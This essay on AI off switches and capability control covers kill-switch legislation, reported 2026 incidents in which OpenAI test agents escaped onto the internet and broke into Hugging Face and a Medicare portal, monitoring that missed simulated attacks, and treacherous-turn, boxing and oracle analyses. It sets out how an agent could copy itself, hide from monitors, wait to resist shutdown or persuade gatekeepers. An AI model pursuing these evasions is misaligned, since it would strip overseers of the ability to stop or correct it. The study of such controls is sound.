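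US Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, and another Republican, Rand Paul, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection stopped the bill from advancing by unanimous consent, but the Senate didn't vote it down. Paul thought the mandate was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought this would only cause delay.

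On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order does not require companies to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly.

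The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models among the proposals under consideration. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* adds that an independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked. These ongoing checks would usefully supplement the federal approach, in which officials verify compliance after an emergency order. A company may believe that it can withdraw a model everywhere, then discover during the emergency that one forgotten service still runs it.

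Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but companies don't have to comply yet. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, rather than its capability. The person with the button usually works for the organisation using the system, so the button need not stop copies running elsewhere. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

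### An off switch for AI development

Newsom said that an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. Researchers at MIRI use "off switch" especially broadly, to mean the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development, whoever is doing it.

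The technical part includes knowing where the advanced chips are, what people are using them for, and how to shut the chips down. The legal part is the authority to order a halt and punish those who ignore it. The institutional part is a set of organisations that can inspect data centres, decide when to act and coordinate with other governments. Licensed chips could work for both this switch and the narrower kind, since an issuer could refuse licences for training a more powerful model.

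Using the switch before a superintelligent agent exists avoids the hardest part of a forced stop, which is that the agent could outwit the people in charge. Companies and governments may still hide their chips or refuse to cooperate. Rival states might suspect each other of continuing development in secret, so they would need inspections that both trusted.

Building this capacity doesn't commit anyone to using it. A government that thinks a halt today would be a mistake can still want the option, just as a factory owner installs an emergency stop without planning to press it.

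A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and make the decision now. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A week earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that neither this plan nor Kennedy's had a timetable for a vote. An American law would stop only development within America's reach, so MIRI's kind of switch would also need other countries to cooperate.

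### Could a superintelligence make itself hard to unplug?

The usual worry about a forced stop is that a superintelligent agent would anticipate it and could copy itself, make people depend on it or persuade them to leave it running. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Succeeding is much harder than trying, but a superintelligent agent would presumably be much better at all three.

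The usual reply is that software needs hardware, and advanced AI hardware is scarce, large and easy to see. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and a big data centre needs its own power lines and cooling plant. People can find such buildings and cut them off even if they don't understand the software inside.

How well this reply works depends on how much computing the agent needs. Suppose its model has a trillion weights of one byte each. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. To run the model, the agent needs enough chips to hold it in memory. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory and uses one kilowatt, the agent needs at least ten chips and ten kilowatts, about the power of three or four electric kettles. Ten thousand separate copies would need 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

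People could easily overlook ten chips, unlike a 100-megawatt site. Scarce hardware therefore does more to limit what a runaway agent can do than to prevent it from surviving. This limit is still valuable because an agent on ten chips has far less capacity to run factories, carry out research or attack many targets at once than one on 100,000, and people gain time to look for it. But the agent could use its ten chips to earn money and rent more, and it might find a way to run on less hardware.

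Instead of owning a building, the agent could rent computers under a false name in a data centre whose location is public, where thousands of other customers run similar programs. Inspectors would still have to work out which customer to cut off. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and report anyone who rents large numbers of chips, although the agent could try to spread its rentals across many companies and names.

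Results from Anthropic show how hard it can be to recognise harmful activity even on a developer's own computers. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic fixed. Because people designed the simulated attacks to test the monitoring, the figures don't show how often it would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but a superintelligent agent would design its attacks with at least as much care.

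If people couldn't find the last copy, they could shut down every data centre that might contain it, but they might depend on the services they would lose. Switching off the gold miner could cut off the village's water, because the villagers have come to rely on its pumps. That dependence can develop without the miner planning it. A superintelligent agent that ran hospitals, power grids and banks could become almost impossible to switch off for the same reason, even if people could still cut its power.

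People can reduce this dependence in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and its listed measures include moving a service to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. The village could keep hand-operated valves and practise using them once a year. An earlier version of the miner is a less reassuring backup because it may have the same fault as the new one. Backups also cost money every year, and a village that has never needed the valves may stop maintaining them.

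The hardest problem is the agent's influence over people. A forced stop still needs the cooperation of whoever controls the account, the power or the licences. An agent that can't disable the switch might convince that person that the alarm is false, or offer them something they want.

The chance of stopping an agent depends heavily on how many people can use the switch and whether they all have to agree. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of talking any one person out of pressing it, and each person decides independently. If one engineer holds the switch, the chance of a stop is 10%. If any one of five engineers can press it alone, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five have to agree, it falls to one in 100,000. But giving each of the five full control also increases the risk that worries Marlin. If a forged order has a 2% chance of fooling each engineer, it has almost a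 10% chance of fooling at least one.

The engineers probably wouldn't decide independently, since an argument that convinces one of them may convince the rest. Expiring licences help here because the agent needs a new signature for every renewal, and if several issuers must all sign, a single refusal is enough to block the renewal. But they don't protect against an agent so useful that nobody wants to refuse.

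A forced stop is therefore most likely to work early, while the agent still depends on one provider's computers and has had little time to spread or win allies. People would also have to prepare for it before they knew they needed it. Manufacturers can't add a licence check to chips that are already in someone else's data centre, and a village needs to have hand-operated valves in place before it has to switch off the miner.

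## Would people use the switch in time?

A stop on request and a forced stop both wait for a person to order them. Someone has to notice that the agent is going wrong, decide to stop it and carry out the stop before it does serious harm. Counting from the moment the agent goes wrong, the switch works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose the gold miner sends its excavators towards the village at midnight, and they will get there at 3:00. If a watchman sees them on a camera at 1:00, the manager takes an hour to agree to a stop, and the excavators halt ten minutes after the order, they halt at 2:10 and the village survives. If the watchman doesn't look at the camera until 2:30, they halt at 3:40, which is too late, and even an instant cut-off would only have stopped them at 3:30.

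A more capable agent works faster, which tends to shrink the right side. The left side depends mostly on people, who don't get faster when agents improve.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI put real dates into the inequality.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 8 July | 18 June |
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June, within about an hour |
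| OpenAI notices | 19 July | By 12 August |
| Time available for a stop | 3 days | About an hour |
| Time OpenAI took to notice | 11 days | Up to 55 days |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and the agents running on them were supposed to stay offline. The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed odd activity on its own network after an alert on 19 July, and staff connected that activity with the attack the next day.

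OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The alarm worked that time, but the staff made the wrong decision. Their mistake is understandable, since anyone would expect suspicious activity during a hacking test.

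Staff also took time to act. They began stopping the tests within about a day of the July alert, but did not report until 23 July that all work with the main model's family had stopped. They shut down one more version on 29 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It had contained it by 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. They went back to attacking OpenAI's network until 19 July, because OpenAI, which could switch them off, didn't yet know what they were doing.

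People could hardly have followed the Hugging Face breach as it happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Reviewing those events at ten seconds each would take a person about 47 hours. Other software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, which is a worry if AI models tend to protect one another.

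The Medicare break-in left even less time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June. OpenAI found out weeks later, when it reviewed the records of billions of agent runs.

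The damage seems to have been small. The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The government's systems hadn't detected the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

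OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Nobody at the agency looked at the email until the following afternoon. OpenAI explained the delay since August by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The agency had gone 84 days without knowing about the weakness the agent had used. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

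The Australian government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone broke the law. The breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

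### An hour to notice and decide

In August, OpenAI set itself much shorter time limits. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

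An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took three days to reach Hugging Face, but too slow, or only just fast enough, for the Medicare portal. The hour also starts only when the monitoring detects something. METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the evaluators had not verified this.

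The new rule's most useful feature is that staff need a reason to let a test continue. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

This matters because most alarms may be false. Suppose one alarm in twenty is real, each stop costs a company £100,000, and an attack that nobody stops costs £10 million. Stopping at every alarm costs £2 million for each attack prevented, a fifth of what the attack would cost. But the engineer on duty will have stopped the work for nothing nineteen times out of twenty, and colleagues with deadlines will remember the delays. If the attack would mainly hurt outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the villagers near the mine, the company may leave the £10 million out of its calculation.

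OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it uses to run the models it monitors.

### An agent that waits

OpenAI's agents showed signs of trouble weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The harder case is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an agent obeys until it is strong enough to resist, so the first visible sign of trouble comes only when people no longer have time to respond.

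The gold miner's calculation shows why waiting can pay. Suppose it could try to disable its off switch today with a 10% chance of success. As before, running on is worth 100, being off is worth 10 and the attempt costs 5. Trying today is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 14, which is more than 10. But if the miner behaves well until its chance of success has risen to 90%, trying will be worth 86. Let *w* be the probability that nobody corrects it or shuts it down before then. Waiting is worth

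$$86w+10(1-w)=10+76w$$

so the miner waits if *w* is above about 5%. An agent that expects its operators to replace it soon has more reason to act early, when they can probably still stop it.

Conitzer points out that a plan to measure an AI's abilities and shut it down if they become dangerous could fail, because the AI may already be able to prevent the shutdown by the time people discover the danger. A long period of good behaviour can't reassure them, since a dangerous agent waiting for an opportunity would behave just as well.

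### Stopping on a schedule

One answer is the regular switch-off and inspection that Tyler recommended. A scheduled stop doesn't need an alarm, and nobody has to make a difficult decision in the middle of the night. The wait until the next stop replaces the time people would need to notice a fault and decide to act. Suppose a fault could begin at any time and takes three days to cause harm. If the operators stop the miner every Sunday, the stop comes before the harm three times in seven. If they stop it every day, the stop always comes first.

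Regular inspections also make waiting less attractive to the miner, because it has to get through all of them. Even if each weekly inspection has only a 6% chance of finding the fault, the miner has about a 4% chance of getting through a year undetected. If it needs a year to become strong enough, it does better to try today, even though people have a 90% chance of stopping it.

This calculation assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the fault. A miner that can hide from one inspection may be able to hide from all of them, just as the same simulated attacks got past Anthropic's monitoring in every trial.

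In early July, OpenAI stopped its tests in time but restarted them without understanding what the agents were doing, which shows how much depends on the inspection. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company took the affected service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that another team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online without permission in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know how significant the messages were.

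The Medicare case is more encouraging for Tyler, because OpenAI found that breach by reviewing old records after every alarm had missed it. Inspectors can take their time with an agent that isn't running. But records show only what an agent has done, and an agent preparing a treacherous turn may not have done anything wrong yet. The inspectors would have to discover its intentions, and it could behave as well in their tests as it did at work.

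### The temptation to leave it running

Tyler conceded that people would have "a strong motivation not to regularly turn off the superintelligent agents" because the agents would be so useful. If inspecting the gold miner takes one day a week, its owners lose a seventh of their gold, and a rival that skips inspections gets ahead of them. After fifty clean inspections, the fifty-first seems like a waste of a day, even though a miner that was waiting for a chance to misbehave would have passed the first fifty too.

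Stopping the agent also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Conitzer imagines an AI that helps people for so long that their survival may depend on it, and then finds a way to shut itself down. People could perhaps go back to an earlier, less capable AI if the shutdown hadn't already done too much damage. The AI presses the switch in his example, but if people had to press it, their dependence would give them a reason to delay, and each delay would let that dependence grow.

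Even after a successful stop, people may restart the system too soon. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers compete over who is comfortable taking bigger risks. He says this is a problem for his own safety valve and for other plans that rely on shutting an AI down when something looks wrong.

### Developers do sometimes stop

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause, announced in August, lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. It stressed that its new safety measures were more than a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

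The pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause. The company said the cost and the research delays were great.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found ways to escape and reach the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. This restart was much more careful than the one in July, which came two days after the company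 took the compromised service offline.

These pauses are evidence that a developer under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence that one would stop in time, because OpenAI acted only after its agents had escaped their limits, and it decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Stopping may also be harder later. Pausing training delays the next product but leaves customers with the ones they already use, whereas switching off an agent that people depend on would immediately take it away from them, possibly because of a false alarm.

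## How does an off switch compare with boxing and handcuffing?

Slow alarms, tired staff and commercial pressure can delay the person with the off switch, but they don't affect a barrier already in place. Suppose the gold miner's designers surround the village with a ditch that excavators can't cross. If the miner sends its machines towards the houses at midnight, the ditch stops them even if the watchman is asleep.

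A ditch that boxes in an AI mining agent works whatever the agent's goals are, whether it has misread its map or has waited years for an opportunity. The engineers who dig the ditch need to understand excavators, but not the agent's goals. This is a considerable advantage while developers can neither choose those goals reliably nor inspect them.

### Stunting, tripwires and oracles

Bostrom's book describes several kinds of capability control, including boxing, stunting, and tripwires. According to *Superintelligence 13*, stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it receives, which makes it a form of handcuffing. A tripwire shuts the AI down if it crosses some boundary. Designers can combine a tripwire with a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave, planted to see whether the AI takes it.

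A tripwire is an automatic off switch. It removes most of the delay, because nobody has to notice the problem or decide what to do. But designers have to know in advance where to put it. A sensor that halts any excavator within a kilometre of the village won't react if the miner poisons the river.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a boxed AI that can still do useful work. This Oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. The owners of a gold-mining oracle, for example, would ask it where to dig, decide whether they liked the answer, and do the digging themselves. In effect, the oracle's plans are switched off by default, since nothing happens until people choose to act. The paper finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

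### Answers can do harm too

An oracle is useful only if its answers change what people do, so a useful oracle can influence the world through its answers. Suppose the oracle wants as much gold as possible and the richest seam runs under the village. It could recommend a shaft that will slowly undermine the houses until everyone moves away. The owners' engineers can check the recommendation, but their check is unreliable if the recommendation depends on geology that only the oracle understands.

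Designers can narrow the channel, for example by allowing the oracle only twenty yes-or-no answers a day. At that rate, sending the owners a one-megabyte design for a better pump would take roughly 1,100 years, so the limit blocks useful designs as well as dangerous ones. But the oracle could still pick out one site from about a million each day, because twenty answers can form 2²⁰ combinations, and one well-chosen site might be enough to ruin the village.

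In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was impractical for a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers. He imagined himself locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, which would give him almost two years to plan for every minute of theirs. He had little doubt that he could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would set him free.

Yudkowsky tested boxing in 2002 with role-plays over text chat. He played an AI in a box, and a volunteer who believed that boxing would work played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could win just by refusing, for two hours, to let the AI out. Yudkowsky won both games that year, then played three more for higher stakes and lost two of them.

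These games show that some people who expect to refuse can change their minds, but they are weak evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would. There were only five games, and the gatekeepers knew that no AI would escape. The players also kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can examine which arguments worked. However, a superintelligent agent would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

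An article in The Spectator notes that an AI that still has to trick or bribe people is vulnerable because they could shut it down. It also reports Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's reply that a superintelligence could get out in other ways and copy itself everywhere, so that people couldn't switch it off. The off switch may work well while the AI is still trying to persuade its gatekeeper to release it, but an escape may defeat both the box and the switch.

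A box can also fail without the agent persuading anyone, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to stay offline found a way onto the internet.

### What the limits cost

Whether the limits are worth their cost depends on how much harm they prevent that an off switch would not. Let *L* be what the limits cost each year in lost output, and *H* the harm if the agent gets past its safeguards. If *q*<sub>switch</sub> and *q*<sub>limits</sub> are the yearly chances of that harm under each approach, the limits are worth having when

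$$(q_{\text{switch}}-q_{\text{limits}})\,H>L$$

Suppose handcuffs would cost the miner's owners 40 a year. Without them, there is a 10% chance each year that the miner will head for the village, and the operators would stop it in time in half of these cases, which leaves a 5% yearly risk of losing the village. Handcuffs would cut that risk by 4 percentage points, to 1%, so they are worth having if losing the village would be worse than losing 1,000.

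For a superintelligent agent, *H* could include everyone alive. Even a small reduction in risk would then justify a very large *L*, so lost output alone is a poor reason to prefer an off switch. The case against the limits has to be that they would reduce the risk by little or nothing.

One reason they might not is competition. *Superintelligence 13* notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving people a safe way to use all its abilities. Someone less careful may then build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the constrained one. The post compares capability control to slowing AI research, which helps for a while but doesn't solve the problem. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a constrained AI might still be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one, or help people reach a more stable situation.

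The same objection applies to an off switch once somebody uses it, because an agent that is off can't compete at all. But until then, the switch doesn't put the agent's owners at a disadvantage.

Designers who stunt an agent must also find a level of stunting that is both safe and useful. They might leave the village off the miner's maps to keep the miner from making plans that involve the villagers. A capable miner could still infer from lights at night or waste in the river that people live there, while a less capable one might drive through the houses because it didn't know they were there.

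In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that stunting eventually conflicts with the definition of superintelligence. If an AI has to be vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks, designers can't keep it safe by making it worse than people at some of them. They may still be able to limit how much better it is. An agent only slightly better at hacking than the systems defending against it is less dangerous than one that is far better.

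### Can anyone work out in advance whether a program will do harm?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment also has a mathematical limit. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a procedure, *Harm(R, D)*, that takes the machine's program *R* and its input *D* and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running *R* on *D* will harm anyone.

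Their proof uses the same idea as the later proof that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. They describe a program, *HaltHarm*, that runs another program and harms people only if that program finishes. Applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so *Harm* cannot exist.

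Suppose the gold miner searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and will flatten the village if it finds one. Mathematicians have searched for centuries without finding one. Anyone who knew for certain whether this miner would ever attack could settle Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It leaves open whether people can prove that a particular machine is safe.

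The paper illustrates the difference with the busy beaver, a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it finishes. No general procedure can identify every busy beaver, but people can identify some with enough work. In 2016, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others had not been ruled out as rivals. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that none of the rivals could take more steps and still finish.

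Designers could also use a cautious checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would stop many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't do its job under those restrictions. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

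The theorem also doesn't apply to the ditch, which makes no predictions. The ditch stops every excavator, including one on its way to rescue a villager from a collapsed house. Because it blocks harmless actions too, it doesn't count as containment under the paper's definition. The paper's proof concerns a filter that must block every harmful action and allow every harmless one, although its title sounds as if it covers all boxes.

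### Halting on command needs no prediction

People can halt a program without knowing what it would have done next. A computer can run a program one step at a time, check before each step whether someone has pressed a button, and stop if someone has. This works for every program, including *HaltHarm*, as long as the program can't interfere with the check. The operators can stop the miner while it is still looking for its even number, without knowing anything about Goldbach's conjecture.

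Deciding whether to press the off switch still involves prediction. An alarm that always rang before the agent caused harm, and never rang otherwise, would have to do what *Harm* does. Real operators have to accept some false alarms, some missed dangers, or both. They can rely less on prediction by stopping the agent on a schedule or whenever they are unsure, or they can wait for visible damage and hope it is still reversible.

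Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that people already live with this kind of uncertainty. Nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people do it every day. The researchers don't think it's obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Unlike smartphone apps, which have a long record and usually no reason to hide what they do, a superintelligent agent might have a short record and a strong reason to make it look good.

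### The four methods side by side

| | Boxing | Handcuffing | Cooperative stop | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The agent can't find a gap, and nobody lets it out | The abilities it still has aren't enough for serious harm | It has no motive to resist, and its idea of "off" covers its helpers | People control something it needs and can't replace |
| When it acts | All the time | All the time | At a signal or a set time | When someone acts, a tripwire goes off or a licence expires |
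| Cost in usefulness | High, because the agent can do little directly | Some output every day | Little until someone uses it | Little until someone uses it, but it may then cut off other users |
| Needs the agent's consent? | No | No | Yes | No |
| How it fails | The agent escapes, or its answers lead people to do harm | The agent makes up for what it lacks, or a rival without limits overtakes it | Training produced the wrong goal, and nobody can tell until the agent resists | The order comes too late, or copies survive elsewhere |

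Boxing, handcuffing and forcibly stopping an agent all depend on people being able to outmanoeuvre it, so they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a box and a forced stop each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one case in a hundred. But if each would fail because the agent understands computer security better than its operators do, the chance that both fail could be close to one in ten.

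A cooperative stop is more likely to fail because of a mistake in the agent's goals, and that mistake doesn't create a hole in the box. Adding a cooperative stop to a box may therefore protect people more than adding a second kind of barrier. But the two failures aren't completely independent, since an agent with the wrong goals is also the most likely to look for a hole.

### A switch needs a small box

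The science writer Brian Clegg, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, doubted that Bostrom had thought enough about pulling the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station that provides the AI with electricity". This works only if the agent doesn't run the power station, can't persuade the people who do, and has no copies that get their electricity from somewhere else. People who rely on the plug therefore still need some boxing, because they have to keep the agent away from the switch even if they let it go anywhere else.

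This box can be much smaller than one around the whole agent. The miner could keep its fifty excavators and its full speed, as long as it couldn't enter one locked hut. But the hut is harder to defend, because a free miner can use its excavators, its money, and its contact with everyone who holds a key, while a boxed miner can attack only through the narrow channel its designers left it.

A boxed agent still needs an off switch because the box may fail. For example, a ditch might be meant to keep a mining agent's excavators away from nearby houses. If an excavator gets across, someone has to halt it before it reaches the houses. And if engineers find a gap in the ditch, they will want the agent off while they close it, because otherwise the agent may get through first. Without a switch, people may be unable to stop the agent once it escapes.

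Boxes and handcuffs can also take away a reason to resist. The original gold miner resists shutdown if it has a 90% chance of succeeding, but accepts shutdown if that chance is only 5%. A barrier that makes the switch harder to reach can therefore make the miner comply without changing its goals. People then have to keep the barrier strong, since the miner will resist if its chances improve enough.

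Tyler's agent needs less of this protection because it doesn't object to being switched off. But if it is exactly indifferent to being switched off, it won't use any resources to keep the switch working, and it may damage the switch as a side effect of another plan. A fence around the switch would be an easy way to prevent such damage.

Some proposals combine the methods from the start. Conitzer's places an off switch between two barriers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* suggested a simpler combination, in which the AI halts and waits for instructions once it is 99.95% sure that it has improved its result by at least 1%. A gold-mining AI would dig slightly more gold than before and then stop, so its owners could inspect its work before telling it to continue. The commenter recognised that the AI would expect further requests and might prepare for them. The AI could also do serious harm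 within a single step, before its owners had a chance to check.

### Paying an agent to stop

Bostrom's list of capability controls includes incentives, which means arranging the AI's surroundings so that the AI does better by cooperating. Carlsmith considers incentives and blocking harmful choices to be separate ways to influence an agent's choices. Suppose the operators promise the gold miner 80 kilograms of gold from their own store if it accepts shutdown, and nothing if it resists. Accepting is then worth 10 + 80 = 90, while resisting is still worth 86, so the miner accepts.

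The miner has to believe the promise. If it thinks the operators are only 50% likely to keep their word, accepting is worth 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50, and it resists. Carlsmith suggests that developers set up a channel to the AI that they never use for tricks or tests. They also have to know what the AI wants, which is difficult if it may be hiding its goals. He thinks they could offer something useful for many goals, such as computing power. Such a reward could itself weaken the box.

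He is most optimistic about rewards for weaker AIs. A superintelligent agent that could easily take over the operators' store wouldn't need to accept their offer. Like the forced stop, rewards work best while people still control something the agent can't get without them.

### Would it take a superintelligence to stop one?

If an agent can out-think everyone who guards it, perhaps only another superintelligent agent could contain it or switch it off. Carlsmith traces this worry to what he calls superhuman strategies. People might be unable to think of such a strategy themselves, so they couldn't block it in advance, which is mainly a problem for boxing. Or they might be unable to recognise it as harmful while the agent was carrying it out, so they wouldn't know to press the off switch.

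This is the main reason for the long-standing scepticism about boxing a superintelligence. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out". He agrees that people would probably need superhuman help to close off every dangerous option, but he doesn't think the help has to come from another agent of the same kind. It might come from a combination of weaker, narrower or less independent AI systems, perhaps with some human work as well. For instance, a program that only looks for security flaws could be much better at finding them than any person is, and it wouldn't need to pursue goals of its own.

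He thinks it matters whether people can trust these helpers, meaning that they can assume the helpers aren't secretly working against their safety measures. If people have to rely on helpers they can't trust, the original problem comes back, because a superintelligence may find ways to collude with its guards that people can't detect. He calls this approach "extremely dicey". Experiments in which models protected one another from shutdown make the worry more concrete, although those models were far from superintelligent.

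Helpers also need off switches. If the miner's owners use a second superintelligent agent to guard the first, they have to be able to stop the guard. A third agent to watch the second would raise the same problem, so the last agent in the chain has to be one that people can stop themselves. This is another reason to prefer weak and specialised helpers.

People may also need less help to force a stop than to build a perfect box. A circuit breaker is no harder to open when the computer behind it is very intelligent. People still need help to notice that something is wrong, find every copy of the agent and protect whoever operates the breaker from manipulation. But if they stop the agent early enough and it hasn't spread, they don't have to imagine every plan it might have.

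Helpers could test these protections before anyone relies on them. If an escape would take five steps, Carlsmith suggests having a team attempt each step separately, so that no single success lets anything out. The miner's owners could test their switch the same way by asking one team to copy the key to the hut and another to disable the alarm. A failed attempt is only moderately reassuring, because the real agent may think of a route that the testers missed.

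Even a perfect off switch would be of limited use if stopping the agent were dangerous. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of AIs that are fighting a war when their overseers begin to suspect an AI takeover. The overseers may be able to freeze the AIs, but the enemy may then invade. A limit that removes one dangerous ability while leaving the defences running could be safer here than a complete stop. Carlsmith thinks a safe alternative exists in many cases, so he treats this as a complication rather than a central problem.

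Carlsmith recommends shaping an AI's goals and restricting its options as far as possible, so that each protects against a failure of the other. He expects restrictions to work best on AIs that are not yet superintelligent, whose work could help people develop better ways to shape the goals of later AIs. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of giving AI systems safe motivations by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. On this view, boxes and forced stops would mainly give people time to learn how to build an agent they could trust to stop when asked.
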